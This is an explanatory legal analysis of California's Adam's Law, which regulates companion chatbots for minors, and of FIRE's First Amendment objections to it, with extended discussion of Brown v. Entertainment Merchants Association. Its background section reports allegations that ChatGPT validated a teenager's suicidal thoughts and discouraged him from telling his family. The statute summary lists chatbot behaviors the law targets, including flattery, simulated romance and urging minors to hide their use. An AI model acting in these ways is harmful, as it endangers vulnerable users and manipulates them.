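# FIRE's First Amendment Objections to Adam's Law, California's Chatbot Law for Children

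## What Adam's Law requires and which constitutional tests apply

Adam's Law is a California statute that regulates how companies offer AI companion chatbots to people under 18. A companion chatbot is, roughly, an AI system that gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with its user. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119), on September 10, 2026, and most of its requirements take effect on July 1, 2027. It sets default time limits for minors, requires companies to guard against certain kinds of replies, restricts advertising, and lets government lawyers and injured families sue.

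In November 2026 the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a US free speech organization, argued that Adam's Law conflicts with the First Amendment's protection of speech. FIRE relied on Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association, the 2011 Supreme Court decision that struck down California's violent video game law. The argument's success depends on the exact duties in the statute and the test a court applies to each.

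### How the law came about

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot. ChatGPT allegedly validated Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help from his family, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a July 2026 bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office, says without "allegedly" that the death followed "coaching by ChatGPT". Padilla wrote the bill with Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a companion app, so a law limited to such apps would not have covered Adam's case.

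California already had one chatbot law when the three legislators began work. The California Governor's Office (2025) announced the signing of Padilla's earlier bill, SB 243, on October 13, 2025, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to operators, the people or companies that make companion chatbots available to Californians. An operator must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for preventing replies that promote suicide or self-harm. For users whom the operator knew to be minors, SB 243 added a disclosure that the chatbot is AI, a reminder every three hours to take a break, and reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images and to keep the chatbot from telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

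The Legislature had passed a much tougher bill in the same session. AB 1064, by Bauer-Kahan, would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or illegal activity, or of sexually explicit exchanges, among other things. This standard is hard for a language model to meet because its replies vary from one conversation to the next, and an operator who has seen one bad reply in testing can foresee another. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 hours after signing SB 243, as Newsday (2025) reported. In his veto message, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee reprinted in *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), he warned that the bill might unintentionally lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He added that adolescents need to learn to use AI safely, and promised to work with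 legislators on a narrower bill the next year.

Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, made the first attempt at a narrower law by proposing a ballot measure on chatbots. Child safety groups objected to its contents and to bypassing the ordinary legislative process, and its sponsors put it on hold. Two nearly identical bills then moved through the Legislature, SB 1119 in the Senate and AB 2023 in the Assembly. LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) records that AB 2023 went to the inactive file on August 30, at Padilla's request. SB 1119 cleared the Legislature the next day, with votes of 64 to 4 in the Assembly and 39 to 0 in the Senate. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) counts SB 1119 among 13 online child safety bills that Newsom signed on September 10.

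SB 1119 changed substantially before it passed, so a reader who relies on an older version will get several duties wrong. The version before the Assembly committee in July barred "excessively sycophantic" replies, which it defined by their purpose or effect of increasing engagement and their likely damage to the user's autonomy. American Innovators Network, a group representing startups, called that wording too vague to comply with and a possible First Amendment problem. The final text drops the word "sycophantic." The July version also required an audit every year, but the final law requires one every two years. A later version imposed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors, according to the bill digests CalMatters (2026) published. Legislators removed that duty and a provision for punitive damages before passage.

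### Who the law covers

The new provisions are in sections 21810 to 21818 of California's Business and Professions Code. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, reproduces the chaptered text, the version the state filed as law.

Section 21810.5 defines a child as anyone under 18 and uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot. That definition covers an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, human-like replies and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human traits and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, a guide from the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) read the definition, whose key word is "capable", as a test of what a system can do, whatever its maker built it for. They conclude that the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The Assembly committee's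 staff went further and named ChatGPT and Google's Gemini as systems that can be companion chatbots. TechNet, an industry association that sought amendments, objected that rules written for an artificial friend would also govern a productivity assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork.

Adam's Law keeps the exclusions in SB 243's definition, which cover bots used only for customer service or business purposes, certain video game characters, and standalone voice assistants. It adds exemptions for colleges that offer a chatbot only for educational use and for employers that offer one only to their own personnel. High schools have no similar exemption, although nearly all their students are minors.

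An operator that excludes minors must still carry out the age determination in section 21811 and publish a high-level description of how it does so, and it can face enforcement if it fails. The rest of the chapter applies only to operators that admit minors.

### Determining age, or treating everyone as a minor

Section 21811 lets every operator choose between determining each user's age and applying the law's protections for minors to all users.

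An operator that chooses to determine age must start with the Digital Age Assurance Act, a 2025 California law. According to Eichen and Leong, the act requires operating systems to ask for a user's age at account setup and then send apps a signal placing the user in one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, and adult. The law treats a developer that receives this signal as actually knowing the user's age group. If no signal establishes the age group, for example when someone opens the chatbot in a web browser, the operator must use the standard in California's 2024 social media law, which requires a company to have reasonably determined that the user is not a minor. The Attorney General's proposed regulations under that law would permit methods such as facial age estimation and identity documents, but would not accept a user's own statement of age.

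An operator that chooses not to check ages must give everyone the minors' version and keep its default settings, including the time limits, in place for each user until it has "actual knowledge" that the person is an adult. A 40-year-old could therefore face a one-hour session limit written for children. The law can burden adults through these defaults as well as through age checks.

### What operators must do for minors

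Section 21812 contains most of the law's requirements. Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, an operator must assess the risks it poses to minors, document the assessment, and take measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it finds. The relevant harms are physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child", highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must explain its methods, cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, justify that choice. An operator that allows minors to use its chatbot must also publish a child safety policy.

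Subdivision (d) then governs the product that a minor actually uses. Four settings must be on by default, and only a parent may change them:

- The chatbot does not carry earlier conversations over into new ones.
- The chatbot sends no push notifications.
- A single continuous session lasts at most one hour.
- Total use comes to at most two hours a day, counted across all the companion chatbots that the operator controls.

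The memory rule is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. An operator may store their past conversations so they can resume them, as long as it does not use the stored material to build lasting profiles. The text also appears to allow memory by default if the operator has effective guardrails to keep its safety measures from eroding. The two-hour daily limit applies to each operator separately, so a minor who reaches it with one company's chatbot may lawfully use another company's.

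Parents may adjust all four defaults through parental controls, which must also let them turn off access entirely for a child under 16. The operator must actively promote the controls with reminders, updates and tutorials. Parents can use the controls only through a linked parent account. Without one, the defaults "shall not be changed", so a 17-year-old whose parents never set up an account cannot exceed the two-hour limit on that operator's chatbots for any reason.

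The law also lists fourteen kinds of behavior in section 21812(d)(5)(A), the provision that bears most directly on what a chatbot may say.

| Clause | What the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from doing |
|---|---|
| i | Encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, drug or alcohol use or disordered eating, or encouraging the minor to cause others physical or severe emotional harm |
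| ii | Trying to diagnose or treat the minor's physical, mental or behavioral health, unless the product is a federally regulated medical device |
| iii | Engaging in obscene matter or sexual abuse material with the minor |
| iv | Depicting the minor or anyone else in such material, including in sexual deepfakes |
| v | Discouraging the minor from taking health or safety concerns to a professional or a suitable adult |
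| vi | Discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor needs to return often |
| vii | Claiming to be sentient, conscious, human or capable of emotion |
| viii | Soliciting gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going |
| ix | Carrying advertising in the chat that breaks the law's advertising rules |
| x | Expressing or simulating romantic interest in the minor |
| xi | Claiming to understand the minor because of a special or unique relationship |
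| xii | Encouraging the minor to rely on the chatbot for emotional support |
| xiii | Giving excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context |
| xiv | Encouraging the minor to get around parental controls or hide use of the chatbot |

The duty is to take "reasonable measures", so one stray reply does not by itself prove a violation. Some clauses are also narrow. Clause xii concerns encouraging children to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, which is different from offering a comforting word, and a separate provision preserves age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect, bullying and other unsafe circumstances. The list is stricter than the time limits, however, because parents can override only the four default settings. A parent who sees no harm in a 17-year-old's romantic role-play with a chatbot can lift the teenager's two-hour limit but cannot waive clause x.

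The operator must also tell minors, in language suited to their age, that they are interacting with AI, repeat that notice periodically during long conversations, and give usage reminders. Its crisis protocol must refer minors to a suicide hotline or similar service. If the operator determines that a threat of suicide or self-harm is credible and imminent, it must notify a linked parent (unless doing so risks serious harm to the minor), give the minor a streamlined way to reach the 988 crisis line or an equivalent, or do both. Minors with linked accounts must be told in advance that a parent may be notified.

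Section 21812.5 requires an operator to preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years if it has sent a parent such a notice, or if it knows a minor has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. If the operator has not yet notified a parent, it must also do so if practicable.

Adam's Law therefore regulates minors' use of companion chatbots rather than banning it. Nothing in the chapter forbids operators to serve people under 18, and its longest passages are written for operators that do. This is the main difference from AB 1064, which would have kept a chatbot from minors unless the operator could rule out a list of foreseeable failures. Even so, some minors may lose access. Parents can shut out a child under 16, and an operator that wants to avoid the risk assessments, audits and lawsuits can exclude everyone under 18, leaving only the age check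 to carry out. Character.AI, whose chatbots play customizable characters, announced a ban on users under 18 in October 2025, after several lawsuits and well before this law existed.

### Advertising, data and audits

Section 21813 forbids operators to show minors cross-context behavioral advertising, the kind that follows a person from one website or app to another. It also forbids using personal information from a minor's chats to target that minor. Contextual advertising remains lawful if it suits the minor's age and the operator labels it clearly. The operator may base it on the minor's age, approximate location and device, and any interest in goods or services the minor has expressed during the session. A minor who explicitly asks for a product recommendation may receive one.

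The same section bars operators from selling personal information they gathered through the chatbot, and largely limits other uses of it to providing the service, keeping users safe and complying with the law. It also prohibits dark patterns (designs that substantially impair a user's ability to choose freely) on the screens where minors and parents find the safety controls.

Section 21814 requires an operator to have an outside auditor examine its compliance by January 1, 2029, or before it first offers a chatbot to the public, whichever is later, and every two years after that. An update that raises the risk to minors also requires an audit before release. The operator sends a summary of the audit to the Attorney General and posts a shorter one online. The full report goes to the Attorney General only on request and for cause, and it remains confidential. Operators with less than $500 million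 in gross revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032.

The act contains two versions of section 21814. The second applies if AB 1405, a separate bill on the registration of AI auditors, takes effect by January 1, 2027. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the bill became law on September 9, 2026. An ordinary California statute from that year would take effect by the January deadline, so the second version should apply. It omits the detailed rules on auditors' independence and competence, presumably because the Legislature left them to AB 1405.

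### Enforcement and start dates

Section 21816 provides two routes to court. The public prosecutors who enforce California's unfair competition law, including the Attorney General and district attorneys, may seek civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore cost an operator up to $50 million. Of the public enforcers, only the Attorney General may seek an injunction.

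A minor who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the minor, may also sue for actual damages, attorney's fees and an injunction. They may sue only over violations of section 21812(d)(1) to (5), which cover the crisis protocol, the safeguards and reminders, the default settings and parental controls, the AI notice, and the fourteen behaviors. They cannot sue under this provision over a missing audit or a faulty age check. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. A plaintiff could still ask for punitive damages because courts may grant "any other relief" they consider proper, but the Legislature removed the reference to punitive damages from the bill, which would weigh against the request.

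The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its rules on chatbot behavior, crisis records and advertising (sections 21812, 21812.5 and 21813) become operative on July 1, 2027. Section 21811, on age, has no such delay, so on a literal reading operators must determine users' ages, or treat everyone as a minor, from January. By January 1, 2028, the Attorney General must open a channel for consumer complaints, and operators must test with minors and parents whether people can find and use the safety features.

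SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special rules for known minors, which removes the overlap between the two laws, as TechNet had asked legislators to do. Because the deletion has no delayed date, the statute seems to have no three-hour break reminder requirement from January through June 2027, before the replacement takes effect. SB 243's general duties, including the suicide protocol, continue throughout.

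### The constitutional tests

The First Amendment binds state legislatures as well as Congress, but courts do not apply the same test to every law that affects speech. A court first decides what kind of law it is reviewing, which determines how strong the government's justification must be. Most free speech cases depend on this choice of test, and lawyers on both sides put much of their effort into arguing about it.

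A content-based law applies to speech because of its subject or message. In Reed v. Town of Gilbert (2015), the Supreme Court treated an Arizona town's sign code as content-based. The code let political signs be larger and stay up longer than signs directing people to a church service, so an official had to read a sign to know which rule applied.

A content-neutral law affects speech for reasons unrelated to what anyone says. For example, New York City required performers at a Central Park bandshell to use the city's sound equipment and technician to control the volume. The rule applied regardless of the music, and the Supreme Court upheld it in Ward v. Rock Against Racism (1989). The two-hour limit in Adam's Law resembles a content-neutral rule because it applies whatever the conversation is about. The clause on flattery seems closer to a content-based rule, since applying it requires reading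 the chatbot's reply. The classification of each duty is contested, particularly where the state can describe the duty as a rule about product design.

Courts normally apply strict scrutiny, the hardest test, to content-based laws. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Protecting children counts as a compelling interest, but a law with that aim can still fail if a less restrictive means would work. In United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a federal rule that led many cable operators to show sexually explicit channels only late at night. The rule was meant to protect children from poorly scrambled signals, but households could instead ask their cable company to block the channels. That would protect children in those homes without limiting what other viewers could watch.

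Intermediate scrutiny is the usual test for content-neutral laws. The law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it need not be the least restrictive option. In 1997, the Supreme Court applied this test and upheld a federal requirement that cable systems carry local broadcast stations, which protected free local television but limited cable companies' choice of programs. For laws that do not burden speech, such as a rule on the strength of bicycle brakes, a court asks only whether the legislature had a rational basis.

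Advertising is subject to separate constitutional tests, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1119 takes from two Supreme Court cases. Under Central Hudson (1980), the state may ban misleading advertising outright, but it may limit truthful advertising for a lawful product only if it has a substantial interest and designs the restriction carefully. Under Zauderer (1985), the state may generally require an advertiser to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" that prevents deception. The committee applied these standards to the notices and advertising limits in the March 2026 version of the bill and found both acceptable. That version also contained time limits and a list of replies that operators had to prevent, but the committee did not test either in its constitutional discussion. Its approval therefore gives the state little help in defending the provisions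 that restrict conversation itself.

Some speech receives little or no First Amendment protection. The traditional categories include obscenity, incitement to imminent lawless action, true threats, defamation, fraud and child sexual abuse material. A state may punish someone for selling obscene films, for example, without satisfying strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court has been unwilling to add categories, and in United States v. Stevens (2010) it declined to create one for depictions of animal cruelty. States may restrict somewhat more speech when the audience is minors. In Ginsberg v. New York (1968), the Court allowed a state to forbid the sale to minors of sexual magazines that adults had a right to buy. Clauses iii and iv of Adam's Law stay close to these categories because they borrow the Penal Code's definition of obscene matter, but flattery does not fall into any recognized category.

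The form of a lawsuit also affects what the plaintiff must prove. A facial challenge attacks a law in all or most of its applications, and a plaintiff who wins can stop its enforcement against everyone. In free speech cases, the plaintiff must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, a comparison the Supreme Court insisted on in Moody v. NetChoice (2024). A claim that section 21812(d)(5) is invalid for every operator and every minor would be a facial challenge. The Senate Judiciary Committee notes that in 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected a facial challenge to the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a children's online privacy and safety law. That challenge treated the whole act as an impermissible content-based restriction, although courts had blocked portions of the act on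 other grounds.

An as-applied challenge attacks a law only as it affects particular parties or conduct. The maker of a chatbot that plays characters from novels might argue that clause x cannot constitutionally stop it from performing a love scene with a 17-year-old reader, without challenging the rest of the law. A win would protect that company in that situation and perhaps persuade other courts. Adam's Law also contains a severability clause, which keeps the remaining provisions in force if a court strikes one down. For example, a ruling against the flattery clause would not, on its own, remove the session limits or the crisis protocol.

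## FIRE's argument, premise by premise

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) began in 1999 as a defender of free speech on college campuses and expanded beyond them in 2022. It litigates, lobbies legislatures and files briefs in other people's cases, and it describes its record as nonpartisan. Its November 2026 objection to Adam's Law mainly argues that companion chatbots are an expressive, interactive medium and that the law restricts minors' access to it. FIRE relies on Brown, the video game case, as legal authority.

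Only those two points are clearly in the November statement. The steps between them must be inferred from the argument's logic or taken from FIRE's earlier writing on chatbots, all of which concerns other bills and predates the final text of Adam's Law.

FIRE also has a stake in the outcome. One of its lawyers represents NetChoice, a technology trade association, in a challenge to another California child safety law. FIRE also filed a brief supporting NetChoice in Moody, the 2024 Supreme Court case on facial challenges. FIRE wrote in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed in a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's death, that the status of AI output has "profound implications for free speech and FIRE's advocacy". None of this weakens FIRE's argument, but FIRE had taken a side on the underlying question more than a year before Newsom signed the law.

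### How FIRE came to oppose chatbot laws

FIRE laid out its general position in 2025, while SB 243 was still a bill. FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* describes state chatbot bills as a repeat of the social media laws that several states had passed, with the same age verification for everyone, rigid time limits and mandatory lockouts.

FIRE objected that SB 243 was vague. The bill then contained a rule on "rewarding" chat features, and FIRE argued that, without a definition, developers would have to guess which speech was prohibited and would censor conversations to be safe. Legislators dropped the rule before Newsom signed the bill. The objection is stronger against Adam's Law, under which operators must judge when a chatbot's praise becomes excessive for its context.

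In that article, FIRE criticized New York's S 5668 most harshly. The bill would have required all users, including adults, to verify their age. It would have fined chatbot providers when a "misleading" or "harmful" reply led to demonstrable harm, and it would have shut down certain companion bots for 24 hours whenever they detected a possible expression of self-harm. FIRE called it a misinformation bill in effect, because the government could punish false statements, or true ones that someone found harmful, whenever it could point to an injury. Minnesota's simpler SF 1857 would have barred everyone under 18 from "recreational" chatbots.

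Adam's Law is milder than the New York and Minnesota bills. It does not ban minors, impose a 24-hour lockout, or penalize a reply merely for being misleading, and an operator can avoid age checks by giving everyone the minors' version. Much of what FIRE wrote about those bills therefore does not apply to Adam's Law, but the objection to rigid time limits does, at least for a teenager whose parents never open a linked account.

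FIRE's *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026) reviewed new state bills at the start of the next legislative season. It objected to blanket notices telling users that they are talking to AI, because they cover many ordinary exchanges where nobody needs a warning. More generally, it treated mandatory labels and disclaimers as compelled speech, in which the government forces a private speaker to deliver its message. It also criticized proposals to forbid training chatbots to give "emotional support", calling them a "direct and amorphous regulation" of a reply's tone and content.

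That last criticism comes closest to the text of Adam's Law. Clause xii allows a chatbot to comfort a lonely 15-year-old, but in a long conversation the operator would have to decide where comfort becomes encouraging reliance. FIRE's word "amorphous" describes that difficulty fairly well, even if the California rule is narrower than the rules FIRE had in mind.

FIRE took the argument to Congress in May 2026, opposing the GUARD Act, a Senate bill meant to keep minors away from AI companions. In its article against the bill, *Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (RealClearWire, 2026), FIRE found many of the same threats in a newer federal proposal, the CHATBOT Act, and in state proposals from Minnesota, Florida and Washington. The article's central claim was that the Constitution does not let any government respond to worries about AI by "broadly restricting protected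 expression". The word "broadly" plainly fits a law that shuts out all minors, but much less obviously fits a two-hour default that parents can change.

FIRE has also run a separate campaign against age checks. In *The ‘papers, please’ era of the internet will decimate your privacy*, published on FIRE's Substack, McLaughlin (2026) argued that verifying someone's age amounts to verifying their identity, and asked readers to imagine handing over a passport photo before discussing abuse, addiction or an embarrassing illness. FIRE published another analysis against age checks on December 2, 2026. Because this campaign mostly concerns adults and anonymity, the November objection to Adam's Law, which concerns what happens to minors themselves, needs a different chain of reasoning.

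### The five premises

Spelled out in full, that reasoning has five steps:

1. *Chatbot replies are protected speech.* FIRE states this outright, and has done so since 2025.
2. *Minors have a right to receive those replies.* FIRE states the right for users in general. For minors in particular, it relies on Brown.
3. *Adam's Law restricts minors' access to the replies because of their content or their medium.* FIRE states that the law restricts access and that chatbots are a medium. The "because" is unstated, and the argument needs it.
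4. *Strict scrutiny therefore applies.* This is unstated, though relying on Brown implies it.
5. *Adam's Law fails strict scrutiny.* FIRE states the conclusion, that the law conflicts with the First Amendment. The reasons why this particular law would fail the test are unstated, and the best clue to them is FIRE's general preference for narrower rules.

If all five hold, the law is unconstitutional, at least in the parts to which they apply. They are not equally secure.

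**Protected speech.** In *Same old playbook*, FIRE attributes the rights to the developers who design a chatbot and the users who write the prompts, rather than to the software, and compares prompting with typing a question into a search engine. A prompt is the minor's own speech, so a session limit stops a teenager from speaking as well as from reading. The rule against excessive flattery restricts only the chatbot's replies, so to attack it FIRE needs either the developer's right to design an expressive product or the user's right to receive what the product generates.

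Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, reached the same conclusion more directly in Techdirt's *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots*. He argued that chatbot outputs are speech because they consist of written words, images, music and code, all of which the law already treats as speech. His argument doesn't address whose speech the output is, which FIRE tries to answer. Courts have not settled whether chatbot output is speech. FIRE's 2025 brief supported an appeal after a federal judge in Orlando declined to hold, at that stage of the case, that a Character.AI model's output was speech.

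**The rights of minors.** FIRE wrote in *Another year* that chatbot restrictions put the government between people and information they have a constitutional right to access. Neither that article nor *Same old playbook* argues separately that a 12-year-old holds this right, or holds it as fully as an adult does. This premise therefore depends on Brown, in which the Court treated minors as having substantial free speech rights of their own.

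Jung's Techdirt article supplies some of the facts that FIRE leaves out. It lists what teenagers use chatbots for, which is looking things up, schoolwork, entertainment and news. In Jung's view, the only relevant unprotected speech is material that is obscene for minors, and the vast majority of chatbot outputs fall outside that category. This helps FIRE most with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, where a daily limit could interrupt work on a history essay. It helps less with an app that only plays a devoted girlfriend. The Constitution protects fiction too, but the state would find it easier to justify to a judge limiting a 13-year-old's time with the girlfriend app than time spent on the essay. FIRE's theory would also be much stronger with a 17-year-old plaintiff than with a nine-year-old, although the law sets the same two-hour daily limit for both.

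**Restricting access, and why.** FIRE's argument depends most on this premise, which has the least support. In the Playboy case about late-night cable channels, the Supreme Court held that content-based burdens face the same scrutiny as content-based bans, so FIRE does not need to show a ban. A daily limit can therefore count as a restriction even though a minor may return the next morning. California went further with social media. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom approved a ban on teenagers using "addictive" social media on the day he signed Adam's Law.

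Adam's Law restricts access mainly through its time limits, which apply whatever the minor is discussing. It restricts content mainly through its list of fourteen behaviors, which limits what a chatbot may say to minors but does not keep them from using it. FIRE's claim about access therefore fits the provisions that look content-neutral, while those that look content-based are harder to describe as limits on access. Calling the whole law a restriction on access to a medium obscures this difference. A lawsuit could challenge both groups of provisions, but it would need a separate argument for each.

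FIRE might reply that singling out a medium is bad enough, and it came close to saying so in an earlier essay. There, FIRE argued that the First Amendment protects the printing press from regulation as fully as it protects the text it prints, and asked for the same standard for AI. This overstates current doctrine. In Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC (1994), an early decision in the dispute over local stations on cable, the Supreme Court said that a law does not face strict scrutiny merely because it applies to only one medium. Special features of the medium can justify different treatment. California would say that the ability to sustain a relationship with a child is such a feature, which a printing press lacks.

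A better reply starts from the statute's definition of a companion chatbot, which refers to a user's "social needs". That phrase could be read as describing a kind of conversation. Even the time limits would then depend on content, because they apply only to software capable of companionship. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about bans on AI companions for minors, arguing that they are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny. California would answer that its definition concerns what a product can do, regardless of what users discuss with it. FIRE's argument against the time limits depends heavily on which reading a court prefers, but its argument against the rules on flattery and simulated romance does not, because those rules refer directly to what the chatbot says.

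**Facing and failing strict scrutiny.** Neither *Same old playbook* nor *Another year* mentions strict scrutiny. Both predict that chatbot laws will be defeated, based on the record of social media laws. *Same old playbook* cites injunctions, repeals, vetoes and blocked implementation in states including California, Utah, Arkansas, Florida and Texas. Injunctions are good evidence of how judges think, but repeals and vetoes are weaker evidence because politicians can have many reasons for them. Newsom, for instance, vetoed AB 1064 because he worried that minors would lose useful products.

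The court record is also less one-sided than FIRE's forecast suggests. In 2025 the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a Texas law requiring age verification on sites with adult content. FIRE had filed a brief in that case, and said the ruling effectively reversed decades of precedent on adults' access to information. If FIRE is right, older victories are a less reliable guide to the next case. But the decision's reach is limited because it concerned sexual material that states may keep from minors, and most of what a companion chatbot says to a teenager does not fall into that category. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to the whole of California's design code as content-based, and that ruling is probably a bigger obstacle to a broad challenge to Adam's Law.

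### What FIRE would do instead

FIRE wants governments to enforce existing law first. In *Another year*, FIRE said the law already addresses fraud, forgery, defamation, discrimination and election interference, whether or not someone uses AI to commit them, and that the person who breaks the law should be liable rather than the tool. Where real gaps remain, FIRE would accept new rules that are "narrow, precise, and focused on actionable conduct". RealClearWire's GUARD Act article likewise called for measures that target illegal conduct and leave the exchange of ideas alone.

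This policy preference also matters legally, because enforcing existing laws is usually the first less restrictive alternative that a challenger proposes under strict scrutiny. The fifth premise holds only if that alternative would protect children reasonably well.

FIRE's list of harms includes fraud and forgery but not the harm that led to Adam's Law, a chatbot encouraging a 16-year-old's suicidal thoughts. California's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide, but a prosecutor would have to find a person who acted deliberately, and there may be no such person at the company that made the chatbot. Existing civil liability law fits better. Adam Raine's parents relied on it in August 2025 when they sued OpenAI for negligence and for selling a defective product.

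FIRE is also wary of civil suits, and told the Florida court that its work extends to cases where civil liability, rather than regulation, threatens free speech. If chatbot replies have the full protection that FIRE claims for them, companies can raise the First Amendment against a grieving family as well as against the Attorney General. FIRE could answer that some speech, such as incitement, can still be punished, and that a family could sue over it. But incitement requires intent and imminent lawless action, and months of sympathetic messages to a depressed teenager may meet neither requirement.

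So there may be a real gap, and by FIRE's own standard a narrow rule could fill it. The duties to guard against replies that encourage self-harm and to refer a minor in crisis to a hotline look like candidates. *Same old playbook* mentions New York's enacted requirement for crisis protocols but offers no separate argument against it, and instead criticizes the bill that would go further. FIRE could defend its position more easily if it accepted those two duties and opposed the time limits and the rules on flattery and romance, rather than attacking the whole law. It would then have to give up the claim that Adam's Law as a whole restricts access to a medium.

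## The 2011 video game decision: Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association

FIRE's case against Adam's Law relies on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Court voted 7–2 to strike down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, but only five Justices joined the opinion that supports FIRE's argument. The other two who voted to strike down the law did so on a narrower ground.

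### What the 2005 law banned

State senator Leland Yee wrote the law, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. Industry groups were planning a lawsuit before Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed the bill, according to *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Assn* (2011), a case summary on the legal information site Justia.

The law prohibited the sale or rental of a "violent video game" to anyone under 18, except by a parent, grandparent, aunt, uncle or legal guardian. Such games had to carry a label reading "18", and a retailer was not liable for selling one that lacked the label. Violations carried a civil fine of up to $1,000. The law did not prohibit parents from buying violent games for their children, or children from playing them.

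A game counted as violent only if the player's options included killing, maiming, dismembering or sexually assaulting "an image of a human being". Because many ordinary war and crime games meet that description, the law added three conditions, all of which had to hold:

- A reasonable person, considering the whole game, would find that it appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" of minors.
- The game was patently offensive under community standards of what suits minors.
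- Because of the violence, the game had no serious value for minors, whether literary, artistic, political or scientific.

Legislators took this structure from the Supreme Court's test for obscenity, hoping courts would treat extreme violence like extreme sexual material. The law's alternative definition covered "especially heinous, cruel, or depraved" violence, but California conceded on appeal that this definition was unconstitutional.

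Associations of video game and software companies sued before the state could enforce the law. A federal district court permanently blocked it, the Ninth Circuit agreed in 2009, and the Supreme Court affirmed on June 27, 2011.

### The majority's reasoning

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the majority opinion, which Justices Kennedy, Ginsburg, Sotomayor and Kagan joined.

California conceded that the First Amendment protects video games, but Scalia still explained why. Games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, as books and films do, and also through the player's interaction with a virtual world. He refused to rank entertainment below political speech, because the two are hard to separate, and wrote that the basic principles of free speech do not change when a new medium appears. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues in *Should the First Amendment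 Protect Generative AI Outputs* that chatbot replies easily pass the same test. California, however, need not make the same concession about chatbots.

In Stevens, the animal cruelty case from the year before, the government asked the Court to weigh the value of a type of speech against its harm to society, and to withdraw protection if the harm was greater. The Court refused. A legislature that wants to treat a type of speech as unprotected needs persuasive evidence of a long American tradition of prohibiting it. Scalia wrote that this holding controlled the video game case.

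California's law was narrower than the one in Stevens because it restricted only sales to minors, but Scalia thought this did not help. The state was trying to create a category of speech that it could restrict only when the audience was children, which he called "unprecedented and mistaken". He relied on Erznoznik v. Jacksonville, a 1975 decision about drive-in movies, which held that minors have significant First Amendment rights. A state may protect children from harm, Scalia wrote, but it has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

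California also could not point to a tradition of keeping violent stories from children. In Grimm's version of Snow White, the wicked queen must dance in red-hot slippers until she dies, and high school students read about Odysseus grinding out the Cyclops's eye with a heated stake. Adults had complained about violent entertainment for more than a century, first in dime novels, then in movies, radio dramas and comic books. The psychiatrist Frederic Wertham told a Senate committee in 1954 that even Superman comics damaged children's ethical development. Scalia treated the video game law as the latest of these campaigns.

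**Why Ginsberg did not apply.** California's best precedent was Ginsberg v. New York (1968), in which the Court upheld the conviction of a lunch counter owner who had sold two "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old. The New York law covered sexual material that appealed to minors' prurient interest, offended adult standards for what is suitable for minors, and had no redeeming social importance for them. California argued that its law regulated violent material in the same way.

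Scalia answered that obscenity was already unprotected when New York passed its law. The state had only adjusted the definition for a younger audience, so it needed to show only that its view of the harm was not irrational. Violence has never been part of obscenity. The Court had rejected an attempt to include it in 1948, in Winters v. New York, which concerned a ban on publications that massed together stories of "bloodshed and lust". California therefore could not bring violent games into the category by copying the wording of an obscenity statute.

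Under this distinction, Ginsberg supports the clauses on obscene matter among the fourteen behaviors in Adam's Law, but not those on flattery, simulated romance and claims of sentience. Ginsberg would also have let California restrict more than obscene matter by using its Penal Code's broader definition of material harmful to minors.

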